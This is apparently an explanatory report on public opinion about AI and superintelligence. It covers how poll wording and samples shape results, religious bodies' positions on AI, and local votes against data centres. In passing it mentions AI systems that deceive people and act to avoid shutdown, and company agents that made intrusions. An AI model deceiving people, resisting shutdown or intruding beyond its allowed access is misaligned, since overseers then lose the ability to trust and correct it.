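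The samples also differ in quality. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, and AP-NORC recruits its panel at random. The AI Policy Institute and YouGov use online panels that anyone can join. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves such panels out of a comparison of AI surveys because they can mislead badly. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

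### How the wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac and CBS asked almost the same question within ten days of each other, yet 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop, compared with only 12% of CBS's. Quinnipiac's option was to stop "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives a reason and sounds temporary, while CBS's option was simply to stop. Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful AI systems", while CBS asked about AI research and development in general, which includes work on medicines. Differences between the samples probably explain some of the gap too, but it seems likely that many people would accept a halt only if it had a purpose and an end.

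The 58% who opposed superintelligence and the 21% who supported a ban were answering different questions. Bryson Gillette described superintelligence as smarter than humans at nearly everything and asked whether people opposed companies building it, so respondents could say yes without endorsing a particular law. The AI Policy Institute made people choose between two policies. One was a temporary ban on any system more powerful than today's, until research proved such systems safe. The other required companies to build in guardrails against extreme risks, such as bioweapons or AI that evades human control. Someone who expects the guardrails to work has little reason to want the ban as well.

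Campaigners dispute whether guardrails would work. If nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, enforcing a law that requires companies to do so would amount to a prohibition. Some of the 66% may therefore have unknowingly backed something close to the 2025 statement. Others may have wanted AI development to continue under supervision, and a forced-choice question cannot distinguish the two groups.

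In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it. That is also close to the 2025 statement, and nearly four times as many people supported it as chose the ban. The ban covered everything more powerful than existing models, including many systems far short of superintelligence. The format also matters, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a pollster reads them only one, and here the pollster mentioned no downsides.

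When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. The institute interprets this more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for a ban. That interpretation fits the other results, but the poll also shows how much support for a ban could grow if governments offered no other form of regulation.

Fewer people take either side when a poll offers a middle option. In June 2026, Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both, according to Roser. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% said AI did more harm than good, 9% said it did more good, and 52% chose equal amounts of each. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an October poll for ABC News, the Washington Post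 and Ipsos that had no middle option, in which 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. So quite a few people who call AI good for society would not say that it does more good than harm.

Young people's answers can even seem to reverse between polls. In a Napolitan News Service (2025) survey in December, 57% of voters aged 18 to 34 thought AI was good for America. Five months later, 47% of adults under 30 told Gallup that it did more harm than good. Opinion may have worsened, since Gallup's figure for that age group had risen by 11 points in a year, but the polls also asked different questions, which probably explains part of the difference.

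The Quinnipiac, CBS and AP-NORC polls worded their questions differently, but in all three, between 5% and 8% of respondents wanted AI to move faster, and more than half thought it was moving too fast or wanted it slower. Republicans are less worried than Democrats, but 54% of them told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the CBS poll, only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop, which suggests that people are more willing to say AI is moving too fast than to say companies should slow down.

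### Reasons for opposing superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's poll also asked respondents about reasons for and against developing "superhuman AI". They first read a description of it, which included a warning that it might follow within weeks or months of AI as good as a human expert. 66% rated human extinction a good reason not to develop it, and 65% said the same of the concentration of power in whoever creates it, so fear and the distributive objection were about equally common. 58% rated ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it.

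In this poll, people who knew more about AI were more worried. Among those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 79% considered extinction a good reason to refuse superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. The test itself partly produces this result, because a high score required knowing that existing systems can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which gives people more reason to worry. By contrast, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development. They know the technology better than most, but they also earn their living from it.

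### Refusing AI that works as intended

Blue Rose asked people whether they wanted the futures that AI companies present as success, whereas most poll questions about superintelligence concern what could go wrong. A world without work appealed to 20%, while 65% rejected it and 15% were unsure. Majorities also wanted humans to make all major decisions (68%), opposed legal rights for AI (72%) and rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI (59%). Teslo, who writes about science and technology policy, calls this a rejection of "AI gone right".

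Teslo's explanation is that these visions appeal to people until they imagine living in them. Workers have influence because employers and governments need their labour. If machines did all the work, people might live comfortably but lose that influence. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human control that could happen without any AI rebelling. Teslo thinks most people sense it without having a name for it.

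Safety research cannot answer this objection, because it aims to make AI do what its makers intend. Proof that a system works is bad news for people who dislike the intended result, such as those who do not want to be ruled by machines, however competently. Their objection is partly distributive, concerning who holds power, and partly about what people believe human beings are for. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's own institute, Cave (2026) similarly argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that society has to decide which transformations it wants.

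Defenders of the companies can fairly answer that a poll is a poor guide to life in an unfamiliar world. "A world without work" may make people think of unemployment and lost wages instead of a secure income and free time. Many people look forward to retirement, which is also life without work. Opinion about IVF may also have changed once people could see a healthy baby instead of hearing about a laboratory dish. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that when Blue Rose earlier asked 12,000 Americans about such a world, they wanted the gains shared broadly. Some of the hostility may therefore depend on who would own the machines.

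That answer is weaker for the questions about control. Generous payments would not restore people's say in major decisions, and it is hard to see what respondents misunderstood when they said that humans should make those decisions. In the Future of Life Institute's poll a year earlier, 65% also thought that replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

The least reliable item in the Blue Rose survey asked people whether they would push an imaginary button to stop AI from advancing. 58% said they would, almost five times the share who told CBS that companies should stop. Because the button would work everywhere at once, respondents didn't have to worry about China or enforcement. The question therefore measures whether people would prefer AI not to advance, and is a poor guide to how many would support a law. Even with such an easy choice, only 45% wanted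 no superintelligent agents to exist at all.

### Salience and vague answers

Opinion has little political force unless people act on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

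People who really expected to die would presumably behave differently. Some respondents may be imagining extinction centuries away, or choosing the strongest available answer to express disapproval. Clearer Thinking asked about 16 separate concerns over AI and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. An answer about extinction therefore partly reflects how much someone dislikes AI in general. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* similarly found that one factor lay behind moral attitudes to very different AI applications.

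Vague questions make the problem worse. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks the risk is tiny but worth watching could honestly say they were somewhat concerned. On the next, more precise question, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments. A prohibition on superintelligence would do little to stop people misusing existing AI.

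Voters who give AI low priority may still be sincerely worried about it. They might rank it below the cost of living because the parties offer no choice on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. The poll in Jain's report also predates the events of September. Multiple-choice questions can understate strong feelings as well as exaggerate weak ones. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes open-ended comments in which dozens of respondents were negative and very few positive. However, the researchers did not formally code the comments, and people with a grievance are more likely to leave them.

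A small number of people who care a lot may matter more than a large number who care a little, as British supermarkets found with GM food. But shoppers could easily switch to another supermarket, while AI companies sell much of their product to other businesses, where worried employees often cannot refuse to use it.

### Worried users

Many Americans use AI without having accepted it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, in which 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. The share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%, while the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%. This is partly because some people have to use AI. Among employed adults, 31% said their job required it.

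That summer the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 63% of heavy AI users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. The gap is small, and people who already liked AI are more likely to become heavy users, so the figures are weak evidence that familiarity with AI will reduce opposition to it.

Trends do not support it much better. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the last year. But that second share had been 40% in 2023 and fell for two years before rising again, so the recent rise could also be temporary. Pew's figures have moved further. In 2021 Americans who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one, according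 to Roser, and by 2026 they did so by more than five to one.

People also distinguish between using AI and putting it in charge. Only about one in ten Americans in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring or parole without human supervision. Campaigners rely on a similar distinction when they ask for a ban on superintelligence but not on existing AI tools.

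### Opinion outside the United States

Most of this evidence is American, and GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of mainly American and British surveys, warns against generalising from it. British opinion is fairly similar. In a YouGov poll of January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of Britons favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports fear about jobs and society in every group surveyed, though people worried somewhat less about their own jobs. Employers and male students were more excited than others.

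People in much of Asia view AI more favourably than Americans do. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans but only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its respondents in China and Indonesia are more urban and better educated than the general population, so the real gap is probably smaller.

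Those answers are not evidence of enthusiasm for superintelligence, because someone in Jakarta may think of a translation app or a better medical scan, and respondents in China may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Still, a ban on American companies alone would leave Chinese ones free to continue, so the campaign needs support in countries where the public has shown little sign of asking for a ban. American and British majorities cannot give or refuse "strong public buy-in" on behalf of people elsewhere.

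### What governments and companies have changed

Trump at first resisted guardrails on AI. In September 2026, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). He met AI company leaders in late September, and in early October he announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). At the end of October, Mousicos noted that no federal AI law had passed. By November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026), but he still opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

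Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, used stronger language. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British law.

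Companies have mainly let more outsiders inspect them. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, employee-like access, and said it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto them (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI began a similar arrangement with four outside organisations in November (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model, to improve security and alignment.

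It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to the public, because the companies had also been embarrassed by their own agents' intrusions and had reason to fear lawsuits and regulators. The measures suit the 86% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. They offer much less to people who do not want superintelligence at all, since an inspector can report that a system is dangerous but has no authority to ask the public whether anyone should build it.

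## Churches and other religious bodies on artificial intelligence

Most religious bodies that have spoken about AI accept it as a tool, and some congregations already use it in worship. Leaders of the Catholic Church and the Southern Baptist Convention warn that people may trust machines as gods, despise human limits, or let a few companies gain power while the poor lose out. The strictest religious objection to superintelligence is that making a mind usurps God's power to create souls, but neither body makes this charge against AI.

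### Turing and the creation of souls

Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed testing a machine's intelligence by conversation, answered what he called the theological objection. The objection is that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so no machine can think. If this is true, engineers who try to build a mind will fail, but they are not taking anything from God. People who call the attempt blasphemous make the further claim that it is wrong to try.

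Turing accepted none of this but tried to reply in religious terms. He argued that saying a machine cannot have a soul limits God's power. God could give a soul to an elephant if he wished, presumably along with a brain good enough to make use of it, and he could do the same for a machine. The engineers would be no more guilty of "usurping His power of creating souls" than parents are, since both provide a home for a soul that God creates.

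The first part of this reply proves little. God may be able to give a machine a soul without choosing to, and Turing conceded that people would find it harder to believe that God would give a soul to a machine than to an elephant. Anyone who has other reasons to believe in souls can therefore go on doubting that machines think. *God, souls, and Turing* (Bringsjord, 2010) argued that the theological objection is much stronger than Turing and most later readers supposed.

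Turing had a better answer to the charge that building thinking machines usurps God's power to create souls. If a machine has a soul, God gave it one, and if it has none, the engineers have built only a machine. A believer who thinks that only God can create souls therefore has no reason to fear that a company will create one, but can still object to the engineers' pretensions. Our Sunday Visitor's *Technology results in ‘playing God’ if it denies reality* quotes the Catholic philosopher Joseph Vukov, who says that playing God means "occupying a role we cannot fill". On that view, the makers of powerful technology may be deluded about what they are, but the technology is not wrong in itself.

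The comparison with parents is the weakest part of the argument. In Genesis, God tells people to have children, but he never tells them to build minds. Catholic teaching on IVF also shows that a soul from God does not excuse the people who prepared the body. The Church regards a child conceived through IVF as a person of full dignity but still condemns the method of conception. A Catholic could likewise regard a machine with a soul as a person and still condemn the way it was made. Its makers would probably also own it and sell its work, which parents may not do with a child.

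### Idolatry, human limits and the poor

One religious objection to AI is that people may commit idolatry by treating something they have made as a god. This objection applies whether or not machines can think. Psalm 115 mocks idols because they have mouths but cannot speak, and a chatbot that speaks fluently may be more tempting to worship than a statue. A few people have proposed worshipping AI. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future, whose stated purpose was to promote a "Godhead based on artificial intelligence". He closed it a few years later and announced its revival in 2023.

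Ordinary users are more likely to treat a chatbot as an authority than as a god. ChatGPT receives 70 million religious queries a week, most often about Islam and Christianity, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT Gets 70M Religion Queries a Week* (2026). Many of these users may want only a Bible verse or the date of a festival. But in October 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was very uncomfortable with efforts to give AI religious or moral authority. A few days earlier a rival chatbot, Grok, had affirmed the divinity of Jesus, according to The Christian Post's *Sam Altman warns against AI gaining religious authority* (2026).

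Other religious critics believe that human limits such as weakness, dependence on others and death are part of the life God gave people, and they object to transhumanists treating these limits as defects to engineer away. This argument is strongest against uploading, which would do without the body. It is harder to use against an AI that diagnoses cancer, since religious people have run hospitals for centuries.

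The argument about injustice to the poor is the distributive objection in religious form, and atheists can make it in almost the same words. The belief that creating a mind is blasphemous would rule out superintelligence altogether, whereas someone worried about idolatry might accept it as long as people don't treat it as a god.

### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the October address

Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), on 25 May 2026. In section 90 he uses the story of the Tower of Babel, in which people try to build a tower to heaven and God scatters them and confuses their language. A news report by Mares, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, quotes Leo's warning against "building a future that excludes God and reduces the other to a means". Leo considers this an old temptation in a new technical form.

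The comparison with Babel is close to a charge of blasphemy, because the builders were trying to reach heaven by their own efforts. But Leo condemns the project of a future without God, not every use of the tools. In section 111 he writes that innovation can be a way of sharing in divine creation, which he could hardly have written if he thought building AI was blasphemous in itself. His view has something in common with Turing's description of engineers as instruments of God's will, though it doesn't commit him to believing that a machine could have a soul.

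Much of the encyclical's criticism of AI concerns power. Leo discusses the concentration of power in few hands (sections 95, 96, 108 and 109) and the case for slowing down (sections 106 and 107), and he calls for "disarming" AI (section 110). He also defends human limits at length (sections 115 to 122). The Church therefore makes both the distributive argument and the argument about human limits.

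*Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis, warned against the idolatry of turning to AI as a substitute for God. It added that people who did so would really be worshipping humanity and would become slaves to their own work.

The Church therefore has more room to compromise over AI than over IVF, which it condemns however clinics practise it. If the AI industry moved more slowly and shared its power, it would meet several of Leo's complaints, but his complaint about limits would remain, at least against companies that promise to abolish ageing and death.

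On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo told AI researchers at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. This argument does not depend on beliefs about souls. If the law treated an AI agent as a person, a company might blame the agent for damage that its own staff should have prevented.

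Pope Leo XIV called for international oversight of AI and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons (Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*). He said the "most urgent" task was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice (Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026)).

Secular campaigners have welcomed Leo's support. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" on AI, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. Tegmark's institute wants a prohibition on superintelligence, however, while Leo's October requests concerned oversight and weapons.

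The encyclical may also affect workplaces. Sol (2026), in *Conscientious AI objectors*, writes that personnel managers are preparing for employees to request religious exemptions from using AI. American law requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless doing so would substantially burden the business. The belief need not match official teaching, so a Catholic could ask for an exemption even though Leo has not told Catholics to avoid AI. Exemptions could protect individual objectors whose jobs require AI, but they would not slow its development.

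### American Protestants

Several years before ChatGPT, about 65 evangelical leaders endorsed a statement of principles on AI (Christianity Today, 2019). The signatories recognised "unprecedented possibilities" as well as risks, and denied that AI could ever equal human beings in worth or dignity.

In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention became the first national denomination to take a formal position on the ethics of AI, according to The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI*. Its resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, rejected both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection". The delegates asked governments and companies to develop and regulate AI with great care, and criticised the pursuit of profit in ways that harm human dignity.

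The Baptists also expected machines to surpass human ability in some respects, but had a theological reason not to be alarmed. They declared that people have worth because God made them in his image, not because of what they can do or contribute. On this view, superintelligence would not reduce human worth. It is more threatening to someone who thinks intelligence is what makes people special. Turing had noticed this in 1950, when he suggested that intellectuals would be especially keen to believe that machines cannot think.

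The resolution ends with a confession that God alone can create life and that no technology will ever "usurp the sovereignty and power of God". This is as much a reason for confidence as a warning, because nobody needs to ban AI to prevent a usurpation that cannot happen.

The convention did not return to the subject in June 2026, although Leo had published his encyclical only two weeks earlier. None of the resolutions in *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) was about AI itself. The closest one accepted digital tools as aids to ministry but stated that they could not replace a congregation meeting in person, or provide baptism and the Lord's Supper. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts set of hot-button resolutions, elects officers* (2026) reports that delegates adopted it.

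Some individual evangelicals want stronger action against superintelligence. In May 2025 the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump asking for AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems, but not autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody could control. Their main reason was the danger, so their objection was fear-based. Moore later signed the call for a prohibition.

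Preachers who connect AI with the end of the world tend to be more hostile to it. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a Baptist church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. "AI wants to be God," he told a congregation of about 150. Hutchinson had been answering their questions, and said AI worried them more than anything else he had encountered in about fifty years of preaching, including wars and the economy.

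Such preachers can draw on the thirteenth chapter of the Book of Revelation, which describes an image that is given breath and speaks, and a mark that people must have in order to buy or sell. Some readers who expect these events may resist AI as the work of the devil, while others may see little point in lobbying Congress against something they believe God has foretold.

Revelation can also provide an argument against restraining AI. The technology investor Peter Thiel has argued in lectures that the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end, could win power by promising to protect people from dangerous technology. He reportedly predicted a world leader who would "abolish financial freedom" (The Christian Post's *4 highlights from Peter Thiel’s leaked ‘Antichrist’ lectures* (2026)). On this reading, the international institutions that Leo wants could be more frightening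 than AI itself. The reading also suits Thiel's interests, because he has made a fortune from technology companies.

The English biblical scholar N. T. Wright considers speculation about the Antichrist a "very American" concern. He still urges Christians to resist handing AI the responsibilities God has given them, according to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026). Hutchinson's sermon is good evidence that end-times fears have reached some churches, but we cannot tell from one congregation how common they are.

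### Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism

These religions have no single authority like the pope, so their positions come from particular scholars, councils and temples. Some have joined Catholics in signing the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched with Microsoft, IBM and others in 2020. It calls for AI that is transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in January 2023, among them Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Chief Rabbinate Council of Israel, and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. Buddhist and Hindu leaders were among those who signed in Hiroshima in July 2024. Signing does not commit anyone to oppose superintelligence, and the principles are general enough that technology companies could sign too.

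Jewish tradition has an old precedent for artificial people. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and discussion, tells how the sage Rava created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira spoke to him, got no answer and told him to return to dust. The story does not condemn Rava for making him. Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether such a being, called a golem, could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided it could not, and argued from Zeira's conduct that destroying one was not murder.

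Some strictly Orthodox Jews forbid the use of AI. In 2023 rabbis of the Skver Hasidic community in New York State told their followers not to use it. They worried that it would expose their followers to heresy and indecent material, much as they had worried about the internet. Their ban doesn't depend on any view about creating minds.

In Islam, only God gives the spirit of life. In a well-known saying, the Prophet Muhammad warned that on Judgement Day God will order people who made images of living things to breathe life into them, and they will be unable to. A Muslim could extend this warning to anyone who claims to have created a mind. However, under a widely used maxim of Islamic law, worldly things are permitted unless there is evidence against them, which gives scholars a reason to judge AI by its uses. Turing's paper is an unreliable source on Islam because he attributed to Muslims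 the view that women have no souls, which is not Islamic teaching.

Muslim authorities have disagreed about whether machines should give religious advice. In 2019 Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched an automated service that answered questions about religious law. Scholars of Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, decided in 2023 that Muslims should not rely on AI for religious rulings, because nobody could guarantee that the answers were correct. Both positions allow Muslims to use AI for other purposes.

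Hindus have no central authority that could approve or ban AI. Many worship through consecrated images, believing that a deity dwells in them once priests have performed the proper rites. They are therefore familiar with the idea that a man-made object can hold a divine presence, whereas many Jews, Christians and Muslims would call such an object an idol. At a festival in Pune in 2017, a robotic arm waved a lamp before an image of the god Ganesha, a ritual that people usually perform by hand. Some devotees object to such machines because they fear that the machines will replace worshippers and the human act of devotion will be lost.

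Buddhists do not believe in a creator God or, in most traditions, a permanent soul, so for them an engineer who built a mind would not be usurping a divine power. In discussions with scientists in 1987, later published as *Gentle Bridges*, the Dalai Lama would not rule out that a computer could one day support a stream of consciousness. Like Turing, he treated the machine as a possible home for a mind from elsewhere. A Buddhist might still object to AI because it could suffer, or because it encourages craving and distraction.

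Both permissive and restrictive positions exist within non-Christian religions, but these examples are too few to show which is more common. None of the rulings described here dealt specifically with superintelligence.

### Religious groups that welcome AI

Some believers see AI as a way to spread their faith. *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), an opinion piece in The Christian Post, asks how Christians can capture the technology "for the glory of God". Churches use AI to translate services live, which lets a congregation worship together without hiring interpreters. Nassar (2026), in *Can AI help ancient Christian communities worship together?*, argues that live translation could also help the old churches of the Middle East.

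Imitating a religious figure is more provocative. A service called Jesus Interactive offers conversations with an AI avatar of Jesus and advertises "Heaven at your fingertips". Rabey (2026), in *New Jesus avatar joins AI-powered religious app boom*, quotes the service's defence that the avatar is "a devotional interface" and makes no theological claim. Christians have long used paintings and actors to portray Jesus, but unlike a painting, the avatar gives new answers in his name, and a user in distress may forget that it is only an interface.

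Kodaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, introduced a robot preacher called Mindar in 2019, modelled on Kannon, who represents compassion. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) compared people who had heard Mindar with those who had heard a human priest. Mindar's listeners found it less credible and showed less religious commitment afterwards. The visitors at Kodaiji were not randomly assigned, but the researchers found a similar difference in a randomised experiment at a Taoist temple. Clergy who adopt AI to attract worshippers may therefore weaken those worshippers' commitment.

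Refusing AI can also be unfair to the poor. DeLashmutt (2026), in *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*, accepts that fears in Europe and North America are justified but argues that resisting AI can be a luxury of institutions with inherited resources. A wealthy seminary that rejects AI can still rely on its library and staff, while a poorer one may have no comparable substitute. This argument is much stronger for translation and teaching tools than for superintelligence, and companies could use it to excuse their own power.

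### Whether belief predicts opposition

If the feeling that scientists are "playing God" came mainly from religion, devout people should feel it most strongly. Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, tested this in seven studies of Americans recruited online. In the first, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable the procedures were. The more a procedure seemed like playing God to the first group, the less acceptable the second group found it, with a correlation of −0.50 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

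In the second study, which is the closest to AI, 365 people answered questions about several technologies, including drones that fire missiles autonomously. Those who thought that drones involved playing God tended to find them less acceptable, but the correlation was only −0.25, compared with −0.45 for genetically modified organisms and −0.43 for childhood vaccines. It accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how acceptable people found drones.

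Waytz and Young then wrote a questionnaire to measure aversion to playing God. In one study, participants divided 30 cents between two real charities that fight vitamin A deficiency. One supported Golden Rice, which the instructions described as the better solution, backed by Nobel laureates. People with a stronger aversion still gave that charity less. The effect was small and no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for politics, religiosity and belief in God.

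Overall, though, religiosity and belief in God did not explain why people who saw a technology as playing God condemned it. In the study that included drones, religious people were no more likely than others to see the technologies that way. When Waytz and Young did find a link with religion, believers usually judged more harshly. An atheist may use "playing God" to mean that someone has taken on a power nobody should have.

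Novelty also affected the ratings. Participants read about an established medical technique and a new one that reduced its risks, and rated the new one as slightly more like playing God and slightly less acceptable. They preferred the new practice when the subject was sentencing drug offenders, so they were not simply averse to change. In the last study, people who first described a time when they or someone else had played God rated the 19 procedures about 0.2 points more acceptable, on a seven-point scale, than people who described cooking a meal.

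That last result fits the idea that familiarity helped IVF win acceptance, but supports it only weakly. Waytz and Young excluded people who could not think of an example, and many more dropped out of the "playing God" groups than out of the cooking group. They checked whether this imbalance explained the result and concluded that it did not. Even so, a shift of 0.2 points after a short writing task is little evidence of how people would react to superintelligence, which none of the studies covered.

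Other experiments suggest that religion can make people more receptive to AI. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, found that people reminded of God were more willing to take an AI system's recommendation. They explain that thinking about God makes people feel small and more aware that humans make mistakes. However, people who take a machine's advice about an investment may not want machines to rule, and a brief reminder of God may not have the same effect as a lifetime of belief.

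Comparisons between countries do not show a simple relationship between religion and opposition to AI either. Nearly all Indonesians tell pollsters that religion is very important to them, yet in the 2024 Ipsos survey they were far more favourable to AI products than Americans. Countries differ in many other ways, so religion may still make some individuals more hostile to AI.

Polls that compare religious groups' views on superintelligence are scarce. In a 2016 Pew survey, highly religious Americans were more likely than others to say that brain implants for healthy people would meddle with nature, but unlike chatbots, those implants would alter the body. In a 2025 Pew survey, 73% of Americans wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. That answer might reflect a devout person's wish to protect religion from machines or an atheist's distrust of both.

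## Data centres, jobs and who gains from AI

Pope Leo complains that AI concentrates power in few hands. Residents of American towns where companies want to build data centres make a more practical version of that complaint. They object that they would live with the noise and pay higher electricity bills while the profits went elsewhere. In November 2026 opponents won nearly every local vote on data centres. National polls find a similar complaint about AI as a whole. Americans tend to expect it to make the economy grow without creating jobs. Most want the gains shared, but many also want work and a say in what companies build, which a payment would not give them.

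### From public hearings to the ballot

Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces the movement against data centres to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the lack of public oversight and the pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Elsewhere the movement grew out of village board meetings and zoning hearings. In Caledonia, Wisconsin, residents persuaded Microsoft to give up a planned site. One of them, the retired bank executive Prescott Balch, had made his living using data centres and did not object to them in general, but he came to think the promised tax windfall was much smaller than it looked. Solman and Buhre report in *Janesville, once a symbol of the Great Recession* that opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

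In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, near Milwaukee, voted by about two to one to give themselves the right to vote on large tax incentives for developers. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, describes the referendum as the first of its kind. It came too late to affect a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, or the $458 million tax district that officials had already approved for it (WUWM, 2026). By 11 August, US voters had decided four local measures on data centres and had favoured limits each time (Ballotpedia, 2026).

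On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 more data centre measures, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 of them (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them outright. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% voted no when asked whether the council should approve data centres for AI (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). The industry's only victory came in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra layer of review for industrial projects.

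Mahoney reports that, in all, 77% of voters sided against data centres. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, which people tend to organise where opposition is already strong, so the votes alone are a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the country. But national polls have found similar levels of opposition. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and a survey by the climate news site Heatmap found 75%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports less opposition in February and March, with 49% against local construction and 21% in favour, but it separately counted the 30% who were neutral.

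Data centres also featured in larger elections. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers", and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine want to pause construction. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, adds that political groups with money from AI investors spent millions to little effect, but grants that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race. A poll published after the election found that more than half of midterm voters considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, although in June only 6% had put AI among their top two issues. These results could both be accurate, because a voter can consider many factors major and the later question included data centres, which people connect with their electricity bills.

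### Janesville, Wisconsin

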